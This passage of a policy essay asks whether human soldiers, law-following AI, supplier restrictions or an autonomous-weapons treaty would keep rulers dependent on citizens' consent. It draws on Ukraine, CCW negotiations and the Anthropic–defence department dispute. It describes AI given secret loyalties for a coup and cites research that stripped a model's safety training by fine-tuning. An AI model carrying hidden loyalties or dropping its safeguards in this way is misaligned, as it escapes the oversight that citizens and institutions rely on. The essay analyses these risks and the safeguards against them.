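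Exploiting a conquered population is somewhat easier than this argument implies. The political scientist Peter Liberman showed in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) that Nazi Germany extracted a great deal from the industrial economies of western Europe. An invader would also lose more in a war between automated countries than the argument implies. Bombing could wreck the factories and power stations it hoped to capture, and their owners might disable them first. Buying minerals would often be cheaper than seizing them. Nuclear weapons would still deter an attack, at least until a rival found a way to destroy them before anyone could launch them.

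Countries without such weapons would depend on other countries for protection. In August 1990 Iraq invaded Kuwait, which had enormous oil reserves and only about two million people. A coalition led by the United States drove the Iraqi army out in early 1991. The Kuwaitis got their country back partly because other governments did not want Saddam Hussein to control so much of the world's oil.

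## Would keeping humans in the armed forces preserve the protection?

Kuwait needed foreign soldiers in 1990 because it had too few of its own. A government worried about automation might reserve some military jobs for its own people by law, to try to ensure that it would always need them. Even a ruler with obedient machines would then need someone's agreement to use them. How far this would protect the public depends on which jobs the law reserves, since some need many people and others hardly any.

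| What the law reserves for people | Would the ruler still need many people? | Could a few people stop an order? |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each attack | No, if one person can approve many | Yes |
| A minimum number of posts | Only on paper | No, unless the posts control weapons |
| Military service by conscripts | Yes, if conscripts do essential work | Yes, though the law would punish them |
| Supplying and launching weapons | Perhaps, depending on the work each weapon needs | Yes |
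| All use of force at home | Yes | Yes, unless machines return from abroad |

The best-known proposal for keeping humans in the armed forces is to require a person to approve each attack. The British campaign group Article 36 began promoting the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. Most campaigners want human approval because they think someone should be morally and legally responsible for killing, and they say little about whether it would give people leverage over their rulers. American policy calls for commanders and operators to exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve each attack.

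Nobody seems to have proposed a minimum number of soldiers to protect people from rulers who no longer need them. The US Congress has set minimums for other reasons, and its defence act for 2026 restricts reducing American forces in Europe below 76,000. If machines did all the essential work, such a rule would keep soldiers on the payroll, but rulers would not need them and could carry on without them if they refused orders.

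The French socialist Jean Jaurès proposed a citizen army in *L'Armée nouvelle* (1911), partly to tie the army so closely to the people that nobody could use it against them. No published proposal appears to apply his idea to an automated army. For it to work there, some tasks would have to be reserved for conscripts. Otherwise the army could train them, send them home and rely on machines. The evidence on whether conscripts restrain an army today is also mixed (Cebul and Grewal; *Divided loyalty*).

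Launching an American land-based nuclear missile already requires two officers to turn their keys together. This rule is meant to prevent an unauthorised launch, not to restrain a president. The nearest proposal for restraining a ruler this way is in *The benevolence of the butcher*, where citizens would hold pieces of a cryptographic key. Nobody seems to have suggested reserving the repair, charging and arming of drones for people to preserve their leverage.

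No one appears to have set out the last version in full either, with human-only forces at home and automated ones abroad. Amodei comes nearest, since he wants democracies to arm themselves against autocracies but strictly limit what they do to their own citizens. In 2022, San Francisco's supervisors voted to let police kill with remote-controlled robots in extreme cases, then reversed the decision a week later after protests.

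Forces stationed abroad can be brought home, however. In July 1936, General Francisco Franco joined a revolt against Spain's elected government, and German and Italian aircraft helped carry his army from Morocco to the mainland. That army included many Moroccan soldiers, who had little reason to sympathise with Spanish workers. An automated army stationed abroad could also be brought back, and police officers at home who refused to support a coup would then have to fight that army.

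### A million drones and a thousand operators

Suppose a ruler has one million armed drones. If the law requires a separate operator for each drone, the ruler needs a million people to consent. But if one person may control 1,000 drones, the ruler needs only 1,000 and can choose them individually.

In a hypothetical country of 30 million adults, perhaps 2 per cent would obey any order the ruler gave. If a million drones each needed an operator, these 600,000 loyalists would be too few, and the ruler would have to recruit at least 400,000 people whose obedience has limits. But a ruler who needed only 1,000 operators could pick one loyalist in 600. Three shifts a day would require 3,000 operators, who would still be easy to find.

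One operator may already be able to control a large group of drones. *Humanity's Last Order* (2026), an essay in Small Wars Journal by James Lacey of the Marine Corps War College, reports an American test in which one person could control 110 drones 97 per cent of the time, and a Chinese announcement that one soldier could control 200. A million drones would need about 9,100 operators at the American ratio, or 5,000 at the Chinese one.

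An operator who controlled a thousand drones could ground them all by refusing orders, and so would have far more leverage than a rifleman. But operators might use that leverage to ask for more money, as Rome's palace guards did. The ruler could also reduce that leverage by designing the system to pass a refusing operator's drones to a colleague.

A law could keep armies dependent on many people by limiting how many drones one person may control. The limit would have to be low, and any army that ignored it could fly more drones with the same number of soldiers.

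### Would an army that kept people lose?

Lacey thinks any country that insists on human control will lose, even if it keeps people only "on the loop", where machines act by themselves but a person watches and can intervene. He imagines a war between two armies run by AI that equals or exceeds human experts at every mental task. Millions of drones attack while software agents fight over computer networks, and the situation changes every second. If one side pauses for a human decision, it loses its forces during the pause.

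But Lacey would still give people several roles. He thinks humans must still decide whether to start a war, because false alarms have nearly caused nuclear wars. Officers would write the machines' instructions beforehand, perhaps tens of thousands of pages. If both sides ran short of drones and missiles and the losing side still refused to give up, soldiers would have to take and hold the ground. He also wants to keep a professional army because he thinks AI might fail in new situations.

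His argument therefore counts against requiring human approval of each attack, but much less against the other versions. It is especially weak against human-only forces at home, because police facing a crowd can take a minute to decide without losing a battle. Citizens probably should not want to strengthen a government that insists on firing within a second. The difficulty is keeping machines built for foreign wars from being used at home.

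The essay also describes a scenario without testing it. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) gives reasons to doubt that armies could automate so completely. New machines often create work for people as well as taking it away. Cars replaced horses, but they also needed roads, repair shops and petrol stations. Computers created jobs for programmers and technicians.

The article describes the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned in the 1980s from a panel advising on President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles automatically. Parnas argued that military software became reliable only because people fixed it while it was in use. For example, the navy flew programmers to ships by helicopter. But a missile attack would last 30 to 90 minutes, too short for repairs, and nobody could test the system realistically beforehand.

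Lacey's opening battle would present the same difficulty. He expects armies to train their AI on recorded exercises and thousands of simulations, and the AI to rewrite itself as it fights. Yet a simulation contains only its designers' guesses about the enemy. *War Is from Mars* appeared before much of the recent progress in AI, so its doubts about the technology now carry less weight than its point that wars are rare and opponents try to be unpredictable. Even if the paper is right, an automated army might still need only a few thousand engineers.

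### What drones have replaced in Ukraine

Ukraine provides the best evidence so far of what happens when an army short of people acquires machines. In *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo-Ukrainian War*, Watling and Reynolds (2025) estimated that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed. Drones have taken over much of the work of artillery and scouts. Ground robots carry ammunition to the front and bring wounded soldiers back. In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade attacked a Russian position near Kharkiv using only ground robots and flying drones.

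All of these machines needed people. A team flying small attack drones usually includes a pilot, someone who helps with navigation and someone who prepares the explosives. Watling and Reynolds reported that 60 to 80 per cent of the drones failed to reach their targets, partly because of Russian jamming. Infantry still had to occupy the trenches, because drones alone cannot keep soldiers out of an empty village for long.

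In January 2025, President Volodymyr Zelensky said Ukraine's forces numbered 880,000. That was roughly 3 per cent of the people then living in Ukrainian-controlled territory, a larger share than the great powers typically mobilised in the wars of the seventeenth to nineteenth centuries. When American negotiators proposed in late 2025 to limit the army to 600,000 after the war, Ukraine held out for 800,000. Ukraine has more experience of defending itself with drones than any other country, and its government evidently did not think drones could replace most of its soldiers.

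The shortage also gave young Ukrainians some leverage. In February 2025 the government offered volunteers aged 18 to 24, who were too young for conscription, a million hryvnias (about $24,000) for a year's service, plus help buying a home. It has also let many first-time deserters return without punishment. In January 2026 the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and that the authorities were looking for two million men who had avoided mobilisation.

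But the shortage of soldiers also led to coercion, as Domar's account of Russian serfs would suggest. Recruitment officers have seized men in the street and forced them into vans. The shortage has also given the government a strong reason to replace soldiers with robots, and Lacey notes that Ukraine wants to hand as much of the war as possible to AI. Scarcity can therefore give soldiers leverage for a time, but it also gives their government more reason to replace them.

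This evidence shows that armies still need people. We can infer much less from it about the war Lacey imagines in the 2030s, because people still steer most of the drones in Ukraine and the AI in those drones is far weaker than the AI in his scenario.

### Europe wants more soldiers

Other European governments have watched the war and decided they need more people as well as more drones. Denmark extended conscription to women in July 2025 and decided to lengthen service from four months to eleven. Croatia's parliament voted in October 2025 to bring back two months of compulsory training. France planned 3,000 places for 2026 in a new ten-month voluntary service.

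Since January 2026, German law has required men turning 18 to answer questions about their willingness to serve. Service remains voluntary unless parliament votes to make it compulsory. The government wants to increase the army from roughly 180,000 soldiers to 260,000 by 2035, with another 200,000 in reserve, and hopes to attract volunteers by paying them about €2,600 a month.

These decisions do not bring back the mass army, though. Even with the reserves, Germany's target is about half of one per cent of its population. Governments may also be preparing for the kind of war fought in the past. The new laws show what defence ministries expect to need over the next decade, and a ministry that changed its mind could cancel a voluntary scheme in a single budget.

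### Jobs kept for show

Reserving a job for people gives them no leverage if the job no longer matters. Britain's Yeomen of the Guard were founded in 1485 as the monarch's bodyguard, but their duties are now ceremonial, and they could not bring down a government by refusing to serve. An automated army could likewise keep a human regiment at every barracks without depending on any of them.

Human approval of attacks can become a formality too. Lacey repeats a report that early in the war in Gaza, Israel's Lavender system identified targets so quickly that commanders had only 20 seconds to decide on each. He also writes that American forces used AI to plan and carry out more than 13,000 strikes on Iran in 38 days, about one every four minutes. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a review of military uses of AI, identifies automation bias, people's tendency to accept what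 a machine recommends, as a common concern. An operator who sees only a map and the label "hostile" has little basis for disagreeing.

An operator may still be able to recognise a crowd in their own capital in twenty seconds. Their leverage depends mainly on whether the weapon can fire without them. Refusing stops the attack if the weapon physically needs their approval, but delays it by only a few minutes if a colleague or a change of settings can supply that approval. A government that wanted to keep human approval meaningful would therefore have to build weapons that could not work without it, and accept the military disadvantage if an enemy jammed the link to the operator.

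### The cost in lives

Keeping people in combat so that rulers still need them would mean that some die in place of machines. Zelensky said in February 2026 that 55,000 Ukrainian soldiers had died since 2022, and outside estimates are much higher. If robots could have done those soldiers' work, few of their families would accept that preserving the public's leverage justified the deaths.

A defender of keeping human soldiers would have to believe that they prevent more deaths than they add. Suppose, using invented figures, that relying on human soldiers leads to 20,000 more deaths in a country's next war, and that a government with an obedient automated army has a 5 per cent chance of killing a million of its own people. If human soldiers cut that chance to 2 per cent, they save 30,000 lives on average, more than the 20,000 lost. If they cut it only to 4 per cent, they save 10,000 and the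 policy does more harm than good. Nobody knows the real figures with enough confidence to settle the matter.

The calculation also leaves out who would die. Armies often recruit from poorer families, so poorer people would often be risking their lives to preserve leverage over rulers for others who stayed at home. Unlike conscripts, volunteers could at least agree to this.

Human soldiers may also make governments more careful about going to war. *Shouldering the Soldiering* (Vasquez 2005) found that democracies with conscript armies suffered fewer casualties than democracies with volunteer ones. Vasquez argued that conscription reaches families with enough political influence to make losses politically damaging. If a government could fight without losing anyone, it might start more wars, and the other country's civilians would still die in them.

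Some jobs that give people leverage are much less dangerous than serving in the infantry at the front, such as policing, guarding sites at home and arming drones far behind the front. Reserving these jobs for people would preserve some power to refuse, with far fewer deaths than keeping people in the infantry.

### Could the machines refuse instead?

If machines could be made to refuse illegal orders, nobody would have to die to keep that check on rulers. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose this in *Law-Following AI*. They distinguish AI agents that obey their users within the law from "AI henchmen", which would break the law for their users. They want AI agents in high-stakes settings, especially government, to comply with core parts of constitutional and criminal law even when their users object. They write mainly about agents that work on computers, but their reasoning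 also applies to weapons.

O'Keefe and colleagues point out that current AI systems can read and reason about laws in ordinary language, whereas earlier legal scholars assumed that programmers would have to translate laws into code. They also propose placing legal duties directly on AI agents, as the law already does with companies. An agent could then have a duty to refuse an illegal order without having any rights of its own.

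Such a machine would have advantages over a soldier. It would not fear prison, so its refusal would not depend on whether others would refuse too. If a million drones had the same training, all of them might refuse the same illegal order at once. But they would also make the same mistakes, and a method of deceiving or altering one drone could work on all of them.

Governments can use laws to repress people. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. A machine that followed every law the government then made would have helped enforce the persecution that came next. Human soldiers occasionally refuse legal orders that disgust them, but a machine designed only to follow the law would not. Making the machine follow just the core of a constitution would help only where that core protects people and is hard to change.

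Someone also has to decide what the law requires, sometimes within hours. On 12 June 2025 a federal judge ruled that President Trump had illegally taken control of California's National Guard, which he had sent to Los Angeles during protests. An appeals court suspended the ruling the same day. A law-following robot in Los Angeles that evening would have needed a rule for which court to obey, and whoever wrote that rule would have greatly influenced what it did.

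Whoever can retrain the machine has even more influence. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) removed much of the safety training from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Models in use now are much newer, but people who control a model's training can still usually change what it refuses to do. A government might therefore buy drones designed to follow the law and replace their software shortly before a coup.

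### Dividing control of the machines

Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups proposes rules that would make this harder. Governments would buy military AI from several suppliers and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup. Developers would train AI to follow the law, let independent groups check it for secret loyalties, and secure it so that even their own senior executives could not alter it without being detected.

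Suppose an army buys 250,000 drones from each of four companies, and the head of one company has secretly made its drones loyal to him. His quarter of the force would be too small to defeat the other three-quarters if they fought. But it may be enough if they wait for orders from commanders he has cut off, since some past coups needed only a few battalions.

The remaining drones would therefore need instructions to resist a coup. But a drone that could attack other drones whenever it detected a coup might mistake an ordinary exercise for one and start a civil war. It would be safer to instruct the remaining drones to protect parliament and the courts, or to follow a commander whom the coup's leader could not easily dismiss.

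The limit on any one person's command also conflicts with existing constitutions, such as that of the US, which makes the president commander-in-chief of all the armed forces. A law could require a second approval, perhaps from congressional leaders or a court, before automated forces operated inside the country. Each person who had to approve could refuse, but the ruler would still need only a few people.

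In the shorter version of its report, Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power. It expects some to be more durable, including terms of use that the supplier enforces through technical means. It also hopes that leaders who see no easy opportunity for a coup will never seriously consider one.

### When a supplier refused

In 2026 the US defence department fell out with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, because Anthropic refused to let it be used for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the dispute in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used a version of Claude for national security work since March 2025, under terms that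 always ruled out both uses.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably. He also argued that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic's representatives that their concerns were understandable, but that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised them and would never have a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would exclude it from defence work as a "supply chain risk", or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions.

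Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do business with it. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department.

Anthropic's refusal had less effect than a soldier's would. A soldier who puts down his rifle stops it from firing, but Anthropic could not see how the department was using Claude and could not shut it down. The restrictions existed only in a contract, without the technical enforcement that Forethought hopes would make such terms durable. Anthropic could only withhold future models, and the department could buy models from other companies.

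Courts have since issued conflicting rulings. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it, and that the company did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk under one federal law. She also said the department was free to choose another supplier. Her ruling therefore protected Anthropic's right to object in public, but gave it no power to control how the military uses AI.

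On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate exclusion under another law. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), two of the three judges held that a supplier could be a risk without intending harm. They accepted the department's fear that people might die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent.

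The majority's evidence that Claude might refuse was thin. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the court cited tasks the model had refused, although Anthropic had since resolved the problem. The California court had found that the best-known refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority also relied on a broader point, that the way Anthropic trained Claude could limit military operations even if the company had no access to it afterwards. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that one of the judges had called the model "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May.

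The case is still open. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear it (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. The California ruling remains in force. A department spokesperson has said that the department no longer uses Anthropic's products (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*).

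The government's side has a serious argument. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the military cannot depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. A company able to stop a coup might also be able to stop its country from defending itself, or to demand favours for its cooperation.

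A supplier's refusal would matter more if its rivals also refused, just as one soldier's refusal matters more when other soldiers join. Some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but OpenAI had already made its agreement. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons might not last, since it rested largely on AI not yet being reliable enough.

The appeals court's decision could also make it harder to sell machines that refuse illegal orders. Claude's restrictions went beyond the law, which these machines' would not, but no supplier could promise that its drones would never mistake a legal order for an illegal one during a battle. If the decision stands, the department can treat that uncertainty as a reason to exclude the supplier and buy from one whose drones don't refuse orders.

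## Would a ban on autonomous weapons preserve the protection?

A government can replace one reluctant supplier, but it would have more trouble getting around an effective ban on autonomous weapons, which would bind every supplier. Machines could still fly, carry explosives and point out possible targets, but a person would have to decide on each attack. A ruler who wanted to fire on a crowd would again need people willing to do it, and some of them might refuse.

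Few advocates of a ban want to prohibit every autonomous weapon. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants to outlaw those that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross takes a similar position. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) notes that armies already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians. Most of these uses could continue under these proposals.

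### A small part of the campaign's case

Human Rights Watch (2016), writing with a Harvard law clinic, answered sixteen common objections to a ban. One was that machines would feel none of the fear or anger that can lead soldiers to attack civilians. Human Rights Watch replied that machines would also lack compassion. It added that even hardened troops can turn on a leader who orders them to fire on their own people, and that a leader with autonomous weapons would not have to fear this. The point takes up three sentences of a long report, which is mostly about whether machines could obey the laws of war and whom a court could hold responsible if they did not.

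The report quotes a writer who claims that most people would rather die than kill somebody, as evidence that people are reluctant to kill. The shootings at Józefów suggest otherwise, but a ruler can be in trouble even if only some soldiers refuse.

Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) pays more attention to repression. It argues that machines would have difficulty distinguishing peaceful protesters from violent ones, and that fear of the machines could keep people from protesting. But before the November 2026 treaty talks, Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots issued a joint statement that warned of unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks, biased algorithms and weaker accountability without mentioning soldiers who refuse orders.

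This emphasis affects the kind of treaty the campaign is likely to get. If autonomous weapons are wrong because they kill the wrong people, better engineering could address much of the complaint. Yet a weapon that never made a mistake would be more useful to a ruler who wanted to kill particular opponents. The moral objection to letting machines decide who dies would apply however accurate the weapons became, and many people share it. In a 2015 survey of 1,002 people from 54 countries, which Human Rights Watch cites, 56 per cent opposed the weapons, most often because they believed humans should always make decisions about life and death.

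### Two more years of talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single country can block a new protocol. In 2021 most parties wanted to start negotiating one on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for blocking the negotiations.

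Members then asked a group of government experts to draft the elements of a possible agreement. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after thirty days of formal meetings over three years. The report defines autonomous weapons, confirms that the existing laws of war apply to them, calls for human judgement and control, and sets out measures on testing and responsibility. It creates no legal obligations. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs.

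In October the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an agreement, with the support of 163 states. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026), only the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it. But the resolution is not binding, and at least 35 of its supporters are not parties to the convention and so have no say in the convention's decisions.

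The convention's members held their five-yearly Review Conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations, and that around 100 countries wanted binding rules. The conference instead gave the experts two more years to develop an "instrument", which can mean either a treaty or a voluntary code. They are to recommend in 2028 which it should be. The conference's president said some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

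This is a little more than the members agreed to in 2021, when they promised only to consider proposals and develop possible measures. They now have an agreed definition and a deadline, but any member can still block a treaty in 2028.

### What the governments say they want

Several governments explained their positions at a preparatory meeting in September. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* includes an automatic transcript of the meeting.

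The United States praised the experts' definition and their paragraphs on human judgement. It said the experts needed more time to work out how the existing laws of war apply, and it wanted countries to voluntarily exchange information about their own practice. In November it opposed binding rules.

Russia said it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, because existing law already covers these weapons. It agreed that people must control them but said each state should choose the form of control. That would let a ruler decide how many people he needed.

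Austria wanted negotiations to start at once and warned that another round of discussion would settle nothing. Switzerland also wanted a binding agreement but was willing to combine it with political commitments. China said it would support any mandate that all members could accept. India, which wanted the discussions to continue, warned against stigmatising new technology.

None of these six governments mentioned the danger that rulers might use autonomous weapons against their own citizens. They were discussing a treaty about war, and governments rarely ask for international limits on their own police.

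### Why a riot would not count

The convention originally applied to wars between states. A 2001 amendment extended it to civil wars for the members that accept it, but expressly left out riots and isolated acts of violence. A new protocol would normally have the same limits. The chair of the expert group described the report's requirement for human control as a way of complying with the law that applies in armed conflict.

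Such a protocol could cover a civil war like Myanmar's, but it would not have covered the first shots at protesters there or the crackdowns in Beijing in 1989 and Bahrain in 2011. It would begin to protect people only once they had organised well enough to fight a war, and by then soldiers' refusal to obey orders might matter much less.

Other treaties set wider limits. The 1997 treaty on anti-personnel landmines forbids its members to use or keep them under any circumstances, at home or abroad, except for a few kept for training. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids nerve gas everywhere but bans tear gas only as a method of warfare, so police may use it against rioters. An agreement on autonomous weapons could likewise end up allowing police to use weapons that it forbids soldiers to use.

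The ICRC warns in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that autonomous weapons designed to attack people could spread from war into law enforcement. Amnesty International (2024) raised their use in policing with the United Nations, and Human Rights Watch wants the treaty to apply in peacetime.

Armies often use a weapon in places its defenders never mentioned. Defenders of cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, used to say that armies could lawfully fire them at a lone target in a desert. Human Rights Watch points out that armies used them in populated areas in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. A government could likewise deploy autonomous weapons in the capital that were built to guard a border.

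### What the drafts would allow

The treaty under discussion would restrict autonomous weapons without banning them all. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, forbids using weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war or whose effects their users cannot foresee and limit. The group revised the text before September, but its chair similarly described the final version as a set of prohibitions and regulations based on existing law. Under such rules, a weapon becomes easier to justify as it gets better at picking out its targets.

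According to the United Nations transcript, the chair recorded on the experts' last day that the definition depends on what a weapon can do, not on what it was designed for. A government therefore could not avoid the rules by promising to keep a person at the controls of a drone that could also attack by itself. But an army may still be able to legally use a weapon that falls under the rules.

The chair also explained that a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning an attack have picked out themselves, such as an enemy formation, rather than anything the weapon finds that fits a category. This implies that a weapon limited to such a group might not count as autonomous. By the same reasoning, drones might not count as autonomous if an officer marked out one crowd in one square and left them to carry out the attack.

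The draft also does not require many people to be involved. It calls for "context-appropriate" human judgement and control, and members have argued about what this means. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair asked members in 2025 whether people could exercise control before a weapon selected its target. Italy said the September text allows both direct and indirect control. Turkey put on record that it does not read the text as requiring constant, direct control.

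The draft suggests limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks a weapon may make by itself. None of these limits requires a minimum number of operators. A ruler with a thousand loyal operators and a million drones could probably comply.

The ICRC has proposed forbidding any autonomous weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The ban would do more for citizens than anything in the draft, because a repressive government wants to target people. It would also be easier to apply than a reliability standard, since nobody would have to judge whether a weapon was reliable enough. A ruler could still use remotely operated drones against a crowd, but somebody would have to decide on each attack.

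The December draft also covers weapons that only injure people, so an army could not escape the definition by arming its machines with rubber bullets. But a treaty that covered only war would not stop police from using such machines. In February 2024, police in the Indian state of Haryana used drones to drop tear gas on protesting farmers. People flew those drones, but the police could automate them without breaking such a treaty.

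The treaty would not cover surveillance. Human Rights Watch raises surveillance mainly because developing autonomous weapons would probably require huge amounts of personal data. A government could obey the strictest ban and still use AI to find a protest's organisers and arrest them before a crowd gathered.

### Could a ruler simply break it?

A treaty would be unlikely to stop a president who was willing to shut down parliament. If the coup succeeded, he would control the courts that were supposed to punish him. Foreign governments might impose sanctions but would probably not invade.

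A ban could still help by making the coup harder to prepare. If the ban covered production and possession as well as use, a ruler would need secret factories, test sites and engineers. Anyone involved could expose him months before he was ready. An officer ordered to take delivery of autonomous weapons would know at once that the order was illegal, whereas an order to move troops might have an innocent explanation.

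But an autonomous drone can look exactly like one that a person flies. A ruler could legally own a million remotely operated drones and make them autonomous just before a coup by changing their software, without needing a hidden factory.

Inspectors would also struggle to verify a ban on autonomous weapons. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026), who work at an American national laboratory, compare AI with nuclear missiles. Under a 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, inspectors measured the neutrons given off by warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz write that no comparable test can show in advance what an AI system will do.

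Inspectors could cut a drone's radio link to see whether it still attacked, but this would only test the software installed that day. It would be safer to build the weapon so that its trigger physically needed a signal from an operator, even though jamming could then stop it from firing. Changing the circuits in a million weapons would take longer than sending a software update, and more people would notice.

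The ban on chemical weapons shows what verification can achieve when inspectors have physical plants and stockpiles to check. By 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had declared. Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. This reduced Syria's stockpile, but international investigators later concluded that Bashar al-Assad's government had again used sarin and chlorine on its own people.

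The ban on biological weapons has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it in 1975 and secretly ran a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Fujimoto and Benz think limits on military AI would be even harder to verify, because software is intangible, changes quickly and often has civilian uses.

The treaty banning landmines is somewhat encouraging, because it has changed behaviour without regular inspections. Supporters negotiated it outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons after failing to get a ban there. More than 160 countries joined, and members have destroyed over 50 million mines. The United States, Russia, China and India stayed out. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided to leave because they feared a Russian invasion. Countries would probably give up a ban on more useful weapons for the same reason.

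Human Rights Watch suggested in 2021 that supporters could take the same route with autonomous weapons. South Africa, India and South Korea have since warned against moving the talks elsewhere, partly because the most heavily armed states might stay away. A treaty without those states would do little to prevent wars between robot armies. It could do more against repression, because a ban on autonomous police weapons in Austria would protect Austrians whether or not Russia signed the treaty.

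### The case against a ban

Opponents argue that a ban would restrain only governments that obey the law. If a democracy gave up autonomous weapons and a neighbouring dictatorship kept them, the democracy might lose a war, and its citizens would then live under a ruler who accepted few limits on power. Amodei has this danger in mind when he says democracies may need such weapons.

The objection that a ban would leave law-abiding countries vulnerable to those that cheat is powerful in war, particularly because cheating is so easy to hide. It is weaker for policing, because barring a country's own police from using autonomous weapons doesn't make the country easier to invade. The citizens of law-abiding countries also have a lot to lose if their police use these weapons, because their rulers currently need the support of so many of them.

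The political scientist Beth Simmons concluded in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009) that human rights treaties had improved governments' behaviour mainly in countries that were neither secure democracies nor settled dictatorships. People there, she argued, had reason to demand their rights and some means of doing so, and they could cite a treaty in court or organise around it. By that reasoning, a ban on autonomous weapons would help people keep whatever leverage they still had, but would do little for those who had already lost it.

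The other main objection to a ban is that autonomous weapons might save lives. They don't panic or take revenge, and they could attack more precisely than frightened soldiers. Russia told the September meeting that these weapons could reduce the harm war does. Scholars quoted by Human Rights Watch think it would be wrong to give up real reductions in harm just so there is always a person to blame.

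Human Rights Watch replies that remotely operated weapons can be equally precise and also keep soldiers away from the fighting. This is true, but a drone that can finish an attack by itself is harder to stop by jamming. Human Rights Watch also argues that very fast weapons could make a conflict escalate out of control, which might kill more people than the weapons' accuracy saved.

Better aim saves bystanders only if the person who sends the weapon wants to spare them. The same accuracy that helps a careful commander avoid a school would help a dictator kill a union leader without damaging the house next door. So opponents of a ban could be right about war, and its supporters right about repression. A treaty could therefore allow some autonomous weapons against tanks and missiles but forbid their use against people, as the ICRC proposes. Some people might then die whom accurate anti-personnel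 weapons would have saved, but nobody has yet shown how many.

### Do states want their rivals to keep people in control?

Fujimoto and Benz suggest why even hostile governments might agree to a ban. They apply to armies the warning by Kulveit and colleagues that competition pushes people out of decisions. The best form of arms control, they write, might be for each country to insist that its adversaries keep their forces under human control. Even a government that distrusts the other side's officers may prefer them to machines that might pursue a military goal without compassion.

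Their example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who was on duty in September 1983 when a warning system reported five incoming American missiles. He correctly judged it a false alarm and did not report an attack. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the satellites' sensors. Both Americans and Soviet citizens were safer because he was free to doubt the warning system.

So a state has reason to want people in charge of a rival's nuclear forces. In an ordinary war, it would also gain if the enemy's weapons had to wait for human decisions, but it would gain from automating its own weapons too. The table gives invented scores for one state (higher is better).

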